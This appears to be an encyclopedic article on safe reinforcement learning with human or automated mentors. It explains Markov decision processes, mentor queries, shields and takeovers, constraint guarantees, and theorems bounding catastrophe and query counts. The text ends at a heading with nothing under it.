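# Safe reinforcement learning with a human or automated mentor: methods, guarantees and failures

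## How a mentor is added to a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one, without being told the right action in advance. This suits problems where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is unknown. It is unsafe when a wrong action does permanent damage, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that addresses this problem. One of its oldest methods is to add a mentor, a person or second program that advises the learner, stops some of its actions, or takes over from it. Papers also call the mentor a teacher, advisor, expert or overseer, and most call the learner an "agent".

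### States, actions and rewards

Time runs in steps. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment (for a drone, perhaps its position and speed) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy, π, is the learner's rule for picking: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In the formulation that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, share with most of the field, learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

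r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a learner with γ near 0 as short-sighted because it favors immediate reward.

The value of a state is the discounted total reward that the learner can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same quantity when the learner takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q*(s, a) is the value of the action when the learner follows the best possible policy afterwards.

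The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the future depends on the current state and not on the states before it (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

The learner normally starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The simplest method is to take a random action some small fraction of the time and otherwise take the action it currently estimates to be best. In a standard exercise, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. Q-learning, a common algorithm, finds the shortest route, which runs right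 along the edge, but the learner still falls occasionally because one action in ten is random. These falls only lose points in the exercise, but a real robot that fell off a cliff could not be reset to the start in the same way.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A catastrophe is an outcome that nobody can undo or make up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty catastrophes create with a learner that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone.

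No learner can guarantee a good result here. Suppose two environments differ only in which of two actions, left or right, leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. They look identical before the learner acts, so any learner picks left with the same probability p in both. It lands in Hell with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so in one of them its chance of Hell is at least a half. More computing power does not change this, and neither does avoiding untried actions, because the untried action may be the good one.

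Every positive result in the area therefore adds an assumption. The most common is that the learner can recover from any error, either because someone resets it to its starting state from time to time or because the environment always offers a route from any state to any other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the counterexample of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Some analyses make a subtler version of the assumption by comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current state. A learner that has entered Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally poor. Plaut and colleagues argue persuasively that this makes such results a bad fit for high-stakes uses.

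The designer can also give the learner prior knowledge, either by telling it exactly which actions cause a catastrophe or by giving it a policy already known to be safe. If neither is available, the remaining option is outside help. García and Fernández think that some outside knowledge is unavoidable in dangerous settings, because a learner that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. A mentor can supply the label without the visit. This still assumes prior knowledge, but now the mentor, rather than the designer, has to know which action leads where.

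### Four ways for a mentor to act

A mentor can demonstrate the task beforehand, answer queries, block individual actions, or take over the controls for a while. These arrangements differ in who decides when the mentor gets involved and in what the learner records.

With demonstrations, the designer decides when the mentor helps, which is before the learner has done anything. The learner gets a fixed set of states paired with the mentor's actions. García and Fernández describe helicopter work by Abbeel and colleagues that uses this approach. A teacher flies the manoeuvres, and the learner fits a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recorded flights and searches for a good policy inside that model. The policy runs on the real helicopter only after this search. The approach is weak in states that the demonstrations never reached. A learner that keeps exploring will reach some of these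 states, and it will have no record of what to do there and no mentor to ask.

With queries, the learner chooses when to consult the mentor. In the protocol of Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees the current state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it sees the action the mentor would take before choosing its own. It records the state, its own action and the mentor's answer, or a blank in place of the answer if it did not ask. The answer is a single action and doesn't include why the mentor prefers it or how bad the alternatives are.

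The method then depends heavily on when the learner asks for help, and the obvious rules for deciding this have flaws. In Clouse's 1997 scheme, the learner asked when its estimates for the available actions were close together. García and Fernández point out that this rule works poorly in mazes, where the true values are close nearly everywhere. In their own earlier work, the learner asked when the current state was too far from any state it knew, but they concede that help triggered by a fixed distance may come too late. Robotics papers call systems in which the learner decides when to ask "robot-gated". ThriftyDAgger, one of the systems in *No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), requests help when the state is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a budget of human interventions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*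 (2025) found that a learner's uncertainty in simulated driving did not match the rule by which a supervisor steps in. It instead trains the learner to imitate the supervisor's timing, which is an improvement only if that timing was good.

In blocking, the mentor checks every action the learner proposes and either allows or refuses it, and the learner cannot override the decision. The mentor can be a person who watches every step or a shield, which is an automated mentor that uses a model of the environment. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shields as permitting an action only if it does not lead to a safety violation. The designer decides whether the learner records the action it proposed, the substitute that ran instead, a penalty for the attempt, or some combination of these. A learner that records only the substitute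 and its harmless result collects no evidence that its own proposal was dangerous.

An override is any replacement of the learner's action at the mentor's initiative, and a takeover is an override that lasts for several steps. In the "human-gated" setting, a person watches, chooses when to take and return control, and supplies the actions in between. The basic algorithm in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* stores the state, the person's action and the next state in a separate memory, and trains the learner to imitate the stored actions. Wan and colleagues describe variants used in two robot systems. HIL-SERL, which trains real robots, puts takeovers into the learner's memory alongside demonstrations and learns from both by reinforcement. Sirius weights each takeover by how reliable the robot has been in that state before. In 2013, Vidal and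 colleagues built a cheaper system that needed only a wireless joystick. One button punished the robot and gave the person manual control, and a second button sent the robot back to learning.

The boundaries between these arrangements are soft. Rosenstein and Barto, whose work of the early 2000s García and Fernández summarise, blended the two sides' actions by a weighted average:

a = k·a(learner) + (1 − k)·a(mentor)

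The learner acts alone at k = 1, and the mentor has full control at k = 0. The learner can change k when it needs help, and so can the mentor when the mentor loses confidence in the learner.

All of this assumes that the mentor's action is useful. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's, as measured by Q*, in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections. The tasks tested skill rather than danger, so the figures do not measure how often people miss a catastrophe. They do suggest that a learner should not treat every correction as right, and *Q-OIL* accordingly uses corrections as soft guidance.

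### What "safe" means during learning

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four uses of the word "safe" in the literature: performing consistently, staying within constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. They regard a way for people to intervene as mandatory in any real application, but say it does not make a learner safe by itself.

"Staying within constraints" can refer to at least three different guarantees. Let N be the number of violations in one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish.

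- No catastrophe at all: P(N ≥ 1) = 0.
- A bounded probability of one: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ, for some small δ.
- Few violations on average: E(N) ≤ ξ, for some threshold ξ.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the inequality P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E(N), which connects the probability of any violation in an episode to the expected number of violations. It holds because N, the number of violations, is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs. So a learner that averages no more than 0.01 violations per episode has at most a 1% chance of any violation in an episode. If the threshold on E(N) is 1 or more, the inequality guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. The guarantee is also weaker when an algorithm discounts violations as it discounts rewards, as many do. At γ = 0.95, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.006 of a crash.

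Limits on the average are popular because they have the same mathematical form as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy example of the damage they allow. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a limit of c on average damage, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. When c is 5, the average is exactly 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than ten units. A policy under a strict limit of 5 goes left five times and then right in every episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that limits on the average are the wrong target when no violation is acceptable. It also reports that when no violations are allowed, existing methods either break the constraint or satisfy it but perform the task very poorly.

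A safety probability needs to specify the time span it covers. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank constraints in three levels: guaranteed, satisfied with a set probability, and merely encouraged. They define the second level for each time step. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 37%.

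Risk also adds up across a whole training run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that can hold the probability of a collision during an episode near a chosen limit while the policy improves, and notes that limiting this probability is not equivalent to limiting average cost. A learner that stays within a 1% limit in every episode may still crash about ten times in a thousand episodes. That is tolerable in a simulator, where the paper's policies were trained before being transferred to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but it would be too risky with a surgical robot. Other methods offer even less protection during training, because they don't restrict exploration and aim only for a final policy that satisfies the constraints.

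### Safe mentors and good mentors

A mentor is safe if its own actions never cause a catastrophe, and suboptimal if they earn less reward than the best policy would. Most real mentors are presumably suboptimal. A safe mentor can earn very little reward. For example, a driving instructor who keeps the car parked is safe but teaches a learner nothing about how to drive. An unsafe mentor can earn a high average reward but occasionally cause a disaster, and a learner that copied it would cause the same disaster.

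Regret is the learner's shortfall in reward against a reference policy that the theorist chooses. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the reference, so low regret means doing nearly as well as the mentor, which is a weak guarantee if the mentor is mediocre. They also describe a stronger 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the learner approaches the best possible reward even though the mentor is suboptimal, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance, however small, of taking the best one.

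That last condition matters because if the mentor never takes some action, the learner gets no evidence from the mentor about whether the action is excellent or fatal, and it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again for that action. A mentor's caution can therefore protect the learner but also prevent it from ever becoming better than the mentor.

### The 2015 classification

In 1959 John McCarthy proposed a program that takes advice, and by 1992 Clouse and Utgoff had a person supplying actions to a reinforcement learner. García and Fernández later wrote the first widely used survey of the scattered work on safe reinforcement learning. It divides the methods into those that change what the learner optimises, through worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criteria, and those that change how it explores, through outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Mentors come under outside knowledge,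 which they can provide as initial knowledge, demonstrations or advice. The survey sorts advice mainly by whether the learner or the teacher starts the exchange.

The drawbacks listed in the survey still apply. Learners that ask for help detect immediate danger but not danger that builds up over many steps. Teachers who decide for themselves when to step in are inconsistent, and the same person may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one. The survey's taxonomy is now dated. It has no separate category for shields, and by 2021 Brunke and colleagues described a literature that had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand.

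### What the evidence can establish

A theorem about learning with a mentor can rule out catastrophe, or bound its probability, in every environment that meets its assumptions, but it guarantees nothing in other environments. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees in general come only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments did not meet some of their theory's assumptions. With a mentor, the first assumption to check is usually that the mentor is always available and always right about danger.

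In simulation, researchers can measure how often a method fails without needing a proof, and a car can crash ten thousand times without harm. The measured failure rate applies only to the simulated world and, if the mentor is a script, to a mentor that doesn't get bored as a person would. Trials on physical robots test the method in the real world, but they are usually too short to measure how often rare failures occur. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

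Evidence of how late a tired person reacts, or how often that person looks away, has to come from studies of people at work and field records of real supervisors, because theorems and scripted mentors cannot provide it. Field records, however, seldom show what the machine would have done if nobody had stepped in.

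## Theorems about learners that ask for help

An early theorem about mentors grew out of the helicopter work that García and Fernández describe. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) objected that the leading algorithms of the time find a near-optimal policy by steering toward states they have not yet measured, and on a helicopter some of those states are crashes. Their first crash happened during manual exploration, when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

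### Demonstrations instead of exploration

Their algorithm does no deliberate exploration. As in the helicopter work, it fits a model to demonstrations, searches for a policy that does well in the model and then runs that policy on the real system. If the policy earns about as much reward as the teacher did, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the data, refits the model and tries again.

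Abbeel and Ng prove that this loop very probably ends with a policy at most slightly worse than the teacher's, and that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Enough demonstrations make the model accurate about the teacher's policy, and it stays accurate as more data arrives. Since the learner could have picked the teacher's policy, the policy it does pick must look at least as good in the model. If that policy then falls well short in the real run, the model's estimate was too high, which can only happen if the policy often visits places where the model is wrong. Each failure therefore adds data from those places, and there are a limited number of them.

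The teacher doesn't have to be good, because the proof only requires a model that is accurate around one good policy. Bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that policy visits.

The theorem limits the number of failed trials, though, but does not limit the harm from any one of them, and it assumes that the learner can start a new trial after each failure. The evidence for safety is empirical. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the dozens of policies they had flown ever jerked the helicopter around as the pilot did. That is reassuring about their helicopter, but the best policy in a wrong model can still lead straight to a fatal state to which the model assigns a high value.

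A polynomial bound can still be enormous. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten-step trials worth at most one point per step, the proof gives about 17 trillion demonstrations as a sufficient number for a tolerance of one point and 95% confidence. Nobody would need that many in practice. Such theorems show how the need for help grows with the problem, but they are a poor guide to how much help is actually needed.

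### Delegation to a mentor who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers a learner that gets one run, with no fresh trials. The environment may contain traps, which are states that make the learner permanently lose a fixed share of the reward it could have had. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for repeated episodes typically enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

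At each step Kosoy's learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor acts and the learner watches. The mentor has to be "ε-sane", which means that two things hold in every state:

- the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value;
- the mentor takes a best long-run action with probability greater than ε.

The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each combining a guess about how the environment works with a guess about how the mentor behaves. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, it delegates to the mentor. If not, a sane mentor would sometimes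 take the action whichever hypothesis is correct, so the action is safe.

The Heaven or Hell problem illustrates the check. The mentor never goes left under one hypothesis and never goes right under the other, so the learner delegates. It sees the mentor go right and rules out the second hypothesis after a single query.

The number of delegations stays small for a similar reason. The learner delegates only when its hypotheses leave real doubt about what the mentor would do, so watching the mentor always teaches it something. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, and each delegation reduces this by at least order ηε on average, where η is the probability below which the learner discards a hypothesis. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε). The learner can still use a mentor who rarely takes the best action, but it has to watch for longer.

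Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regret bound shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the bound on delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Both bounds also include a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For a learner that looks about a million steps ahead, 1 − γ is one millionth, and the terms in 1 − γ are about 0.03 and 32. With ten hypotheses, N^(3/2) is also about 32, which raises the regret bound to 1, the worst possible value, and the delegation bound to about 1,000. The guarantee then becomes informative only over much longer horizons.

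It also leaves some risk of a trap, because the learner discards unlikely hypotheses and one of those could be true. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most of order ηN, and η shrinks as the horizon grows.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier version of the theory, which required the mentor to choose the best action more often than any other. In the later version, the learner observes its rewards, and the mentor needs only a small chance of choosing the best action. But the mentor must be sane in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. This is a very strong requirement, because a surgeon, for example, may be entirely safe in operations they began but much less safe when a machine hands over halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

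In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner asks for help by specifying a policy and receives a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs from the current state. In a large class of environments with traps, the algorithm has regret of order √T after T steps and needs on the order of log T transitions from roll-outs. Both bounds also depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues note that this makes both proportional to T in the worst case. Whoever supplies the roll-outs must also be able to run a possibly fatal policy without suffering the consequences, which seems to require a good simulator.

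### Survival as a product

Kosoy assumes a finite set of states, as do Maillard and colleagues, so a learner with enough time could ask for help in every state. A real robot almost never sees the same state twice, so it has to decide whether what the mentor did in one state is a good guide to what to do in another.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem with survival as the only goal. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that the learner gets through step t without a catastrophe if it takes action a in state s, given that it has survived so far. Its chance of surviving all T steps is the product

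μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

The learner's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its chances of surviving each step. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, it can run an average risk of only about one in a hundred million per step. Most results in learning theory require only that the average regret per step go to zero, which would allow a thousand fatal mistakes in a million steps. Here the total regret, meaning the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, has to go to zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. This is possible only because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful in a longer run.

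The learner never observes μ. In reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened, and never how likely it was. All its information comes from queries, so it needs some link between states. The link is an assumption called local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s. For some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the change in the chance of survival when the learner, in state s, copies what the mentor did in s′ instead of what the mentor would do in s. The right side is L times the distance between the states. If L is 1 and the states are 0.001 apart, copying the action from s′ lowers the chance of survival by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer.

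Plaut and colleagues prove that with local generalization as the only assumption, any learner whose query rate goes to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in the next.

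Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1, and at most 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and in those the learner guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving the run is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The learner also needs a mentor whose policy is learnable. It must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must not be too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires the environment to be "smooth", meaning that it cannot concentrate the next state on a tiny region. If the environment is fully adversarial, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is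 the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor. This is a much stricter requirement than a finite VC dimension. For example, the class of cutoff rules on a line ("brake if the distance is below c") has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

### The algorithm and its three reductions

At each step, the learner predicts what the mentor would do. If its stored queries include a state within distance ε of the current one in which the mentor took that same action, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, it queries the mentor, copies the answer and stores it. It also makes some queries at random to keep improving its predictions.

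The learner counts a nearby stored state only if the mentor took the same action there that the learner now proposes. If the mentor braked in every nearby stored state and the learner proposes to accelerate, none of those states counts, even if there are dozens. When the learner acts without asking for help, its action may still differ from what the mentor would do now. But the mentor took that action in a stored state within distance ε, so by local generalization the resulting loss is at most Lε.

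The learner in the 2024 paper predicts with Hedge, a standard algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, shows that any good prediction algorithm works, and extends the result from survival to reward. Its proof chains three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

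The chain of reductions starts from a game in which mistakes do no harm. The learner predicts the mentor's action and is always told the right answer afterwards. For learnable classes, known algorithms make few mistakes in this game, at most d if the Littlestone dimension is d and on the order of d log T in the smooth case. In the first reduction, the learner asks for the answer only at random, about k times in T steps, and trains only on the answers it gets. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by about T/k.

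The second reduction allows for catastrophe and adds the distance check. Each remaining mistake reduces survival by at most Lε, so the total loss is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The check needs enough extra queries for balls of radius ε to cover the region the learner visits. In n dimensions that takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ balls, so the number of queries grows quickly as ε shrinks.

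The third reduction goes from survival to reward without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the learner's shortfall in reward into the part from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the part from taking worse actions in those states. Since the learner never sees μ, the survival bound holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, so they can set μ to certain transition probabilities. This turns the survival bound into a bound on how far the learner's states drift from the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, drift can reduce total reward by at most T, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in survival.

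### The bounds for a million steps

The paper sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state. The number of queries then grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the regret in survival shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms for a million steps are as follows.

| Dimensions | Distance ε that counts as familiar | Queries | Factor on mistakes, T/k | Regret in survival |
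|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 1.9 | 0.53 |

The last column is the product of the distance and the factor on mistakes, and it equals the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. In one dimension the learner asks 3.2% of the time and loses about 0.032 in survival. In ten dimensions it asks more than half the time, and the guarantee is still nearly worthless. A drone's position and velocity alone make up six dimensions, for which the share of steps and the loss in survival are both about 0.37. At ten seconds per answer, 32,000 queries would take a person about 88 hours, and 534,000 would take almost 1,500.

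The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so including the logarithm raises the regret bound after a million steps to about 0.44 in one dimension and above 1 in two, where it guarantees nothing, even with L and d equal to 1. Ignoring the logarithm again, reducing the regret term to 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps in one dimension, 10¹² in two and 10⁴⁴ in ten.

The bound on reward has the same exponent as the bound on queries, so in one dimension the learner ends up about 32,000 points behind the mentor, out of a possible million. That average loss is small, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since a 3% chance of losing everything at the start would produce nearly the same figure.

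In the 2024 paper, queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). In one dimension, with T = 1,000,000, that means 100,000 queries and a regret of 0.01, which is roughly three times the queries and a third of the regret of the other version. In ten dimensions, the two versions barely differ.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries is "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that demonstrations collected in advance could improve the bounds considerably, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. I read the theorem as proof that such a guarantee is possible, which was not obvious, but as little evidence of how much supervision a real system needs.

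### Similarity and a predictable mentor

The learner only needs to measure the distance to the nearest relevant query. It doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of the features that make two states similar. But as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge, measuring this distance amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which nobody can do. A camera may record a wet road and an icy road as almost the same picture. If the learner's distance measure also treats the two roads as almost the same, the learner will not ask for help on the ice.

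A large L has a similar effect. If L is 1,000, a familiar distance of 0.001 allows a mistake that removes all chance of survival. The algorithm runs the same way whether L is 1 or 1,000, so a learner that isn't given L cannot calculate how safe it is. The learner also needs local generalization. If it survives only by matching the mentor exactly, it must make no mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible to guarantee even for a class with a finite VC dimension in a smooth environment.

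Requiring a learnable class is partly a computational problem. The 2024 algorithm replaces an infinite class with a finite set of representative policies and keeps a weight for each. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, the bound on the size of this set is 410,000 when the VC dimension is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ when it is 10.

The assumption also requires the mentor to have a fixed policy that gives one answer per state, and to answer before the learner has to act. A mentor who brakes one day and swerves another in the same state has no such policy. The model also excludes slow answers and lapses of attention. A tired mentor could perhaps count as having a fixed policy if the state included the mentor's tiredness, but the learner would then have to observe that tiredness, and the state would have one more dimension.

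### Inheriting the mentor's risk, or outgrowing the mentor

Regret is measured against the mentor, so the mentor's own risk carries over to the learner. If the mentor would survive the run with a probability of 90% and the regret is 0.03, the learner is guaranteed only an 87% chance of survival. Over a long enough run, a mentor with any fixed risk per step will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so matching that mentor does not make the learner safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice is sensible, but it makes showing that the mentor is safe the hardest part of the safety case.

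The learner cannot learn to outperform a mediocre mentor either, because it would not use rewards even if it could observe them. If the mentor always drives at 20 km/h, the learner will drive at about 20 km/h.

Kosoy's learner can do better. If the mentor occasionally drives at 50 and every hypothesis the learner is considering allows for this, the learner may conclude that 50 is safe, find that it brings more reward, and drive at 50 from then on. In an extreme case Kosoy gives, every action is safe, so even a mentor who acts at random counts as sane. Always delegating to that mentor would be a poor strategy, but the learner still approaches the best possible reward.

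This ability depends heavily on the mentor being perfectly safe. If the mentor makes a fatal choice once in 10,000 steps, a learner under the assumptions of Plaut and colleagues takes on roughly the same risk. Kosoy's theorem no longer applies, and its learner could do worse than the mentor, because it treats anything the mentor might do as safe. If the fatal action scores highly under a plausible hypothesis, that learner may choose it at the first opportunity. Imitation is therefore the safer of the two designs when the mentor is very good but fallible.

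### Abstaining when there is no mentor

As the number of deployed systems grows, having a human supervise each one may become impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask what a learner can do alone if it can always choose to do nothing. At each step, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial at one reference point, and its reward changes at a rate of at most L as inputs move away from that point.

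If inputs very far from the reference point are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very far from that point, no learner can do well, because finding out whether committing is good risks a disastrous loss.

The algorithm draws a trusted region around the reference point, with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. After that it abstains in the cell for good. Its regret is at most of the order of

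(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the price of abstaining on distant inputs that might have been fine.

For any fixed distribution of inputs, this bound grows more slowly than T, but its logarithmic factors make it weak unless T is very large. In one dimension with a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and (ln T)² is 191, so the first term is 1.9 million. A learner that abstained on every step would have a regret of at most T, which is one million here. With constants dropped, the bound falls below T only after about 24 million steps in one dimension and about 10²⁰ in two.

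Giving up the mentor has other drawbacks. The learner makes mistakes inside the trusted region, and a single mistake can lose roughly L ln T, which is about 14 points when L is 1 and T is a million steps. Liaw and Plaut regard such losses as bad but not catastrophic, since a long enough run can make up for them. They acknowledge that this is a weaker notion of catastrophe than a trap. The algorithm also has to know L and the noise level. The learner learns only when to use the skill it already has, and its actions don't affect which inputs come next.

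The most important requirement is that doing nothing is safe. A diagnostic program meets it if the program can leave a scan to the hospital's usual procedure, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway has no action that reliably gives a reward of 0.

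## Theorems about Bayesian learners that defer to a mentor

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, and its guarantee depends on one of them being true. Nobody can write such a list for the real world. Another group of theorems is about a learner that starts with every hypothesis a computer program can express. This avoids the problem, but no computer can run this learner exactly.

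The model for these learners is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts by giving every computable environment a probability that falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that describes it. If that program is ten bits longer, the environment gets about a thousandth of the probability. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments that remain possible. It doesn't need states to repeat, or the measure of distance between states that Plaut and colleagues rely on.

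AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, so a bad set of starting probabilities can prevent it from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is almost sure that any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from that policy and never finds out that the belief is false.

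### Destroyed or incapacitated

A learner that explores enough will not get stuck like this. The formal goal is "strong asymptotic optimality", which means that in every computable environment, the learner eventually does nearly as well as possible from whatever situation it is in by then. This is a weak standard, since a learner already in a trap meets it easily. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even meeting this standard is dangerous.

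They prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the learner eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability ε. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated". They chose this word because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also seems too strong for a robot whose owner has moved it to a padded room.

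The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Reward can still reach its maximum infinitely often, as long as it doesn't stay there.

The proof first shows that the learner must try everything. Suppose it has tried some risky manoeuvre 50 times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Consider a second environment that is identical except that the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, and the learner's experience is the same in both because it never makes the 51st attempt. In the second environment, it permanently misses a reward well above what it gets, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. A learner that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep trying the manoeuvre. If each attempt has at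 least a 1% chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1% and keeps falling with further attempts.

The theorem doesn't bound when the disaster happens, and it might take an enormous number of steps. The theorem also depends on the learner being unable to rule out any computable environment in advance. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that the three best-known asymptotically optimal learners for general environments all try everything, even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

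The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian learner that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The learner initially assigns a probability of one half to its giving 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it always gives 0 rises to 99%. The expected value of trying again is then at most about 0.455, so the learner takes the first action, even though the second may give a higher reward and the learner can only find out by trying it.

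### Leaving exploration to the mentor

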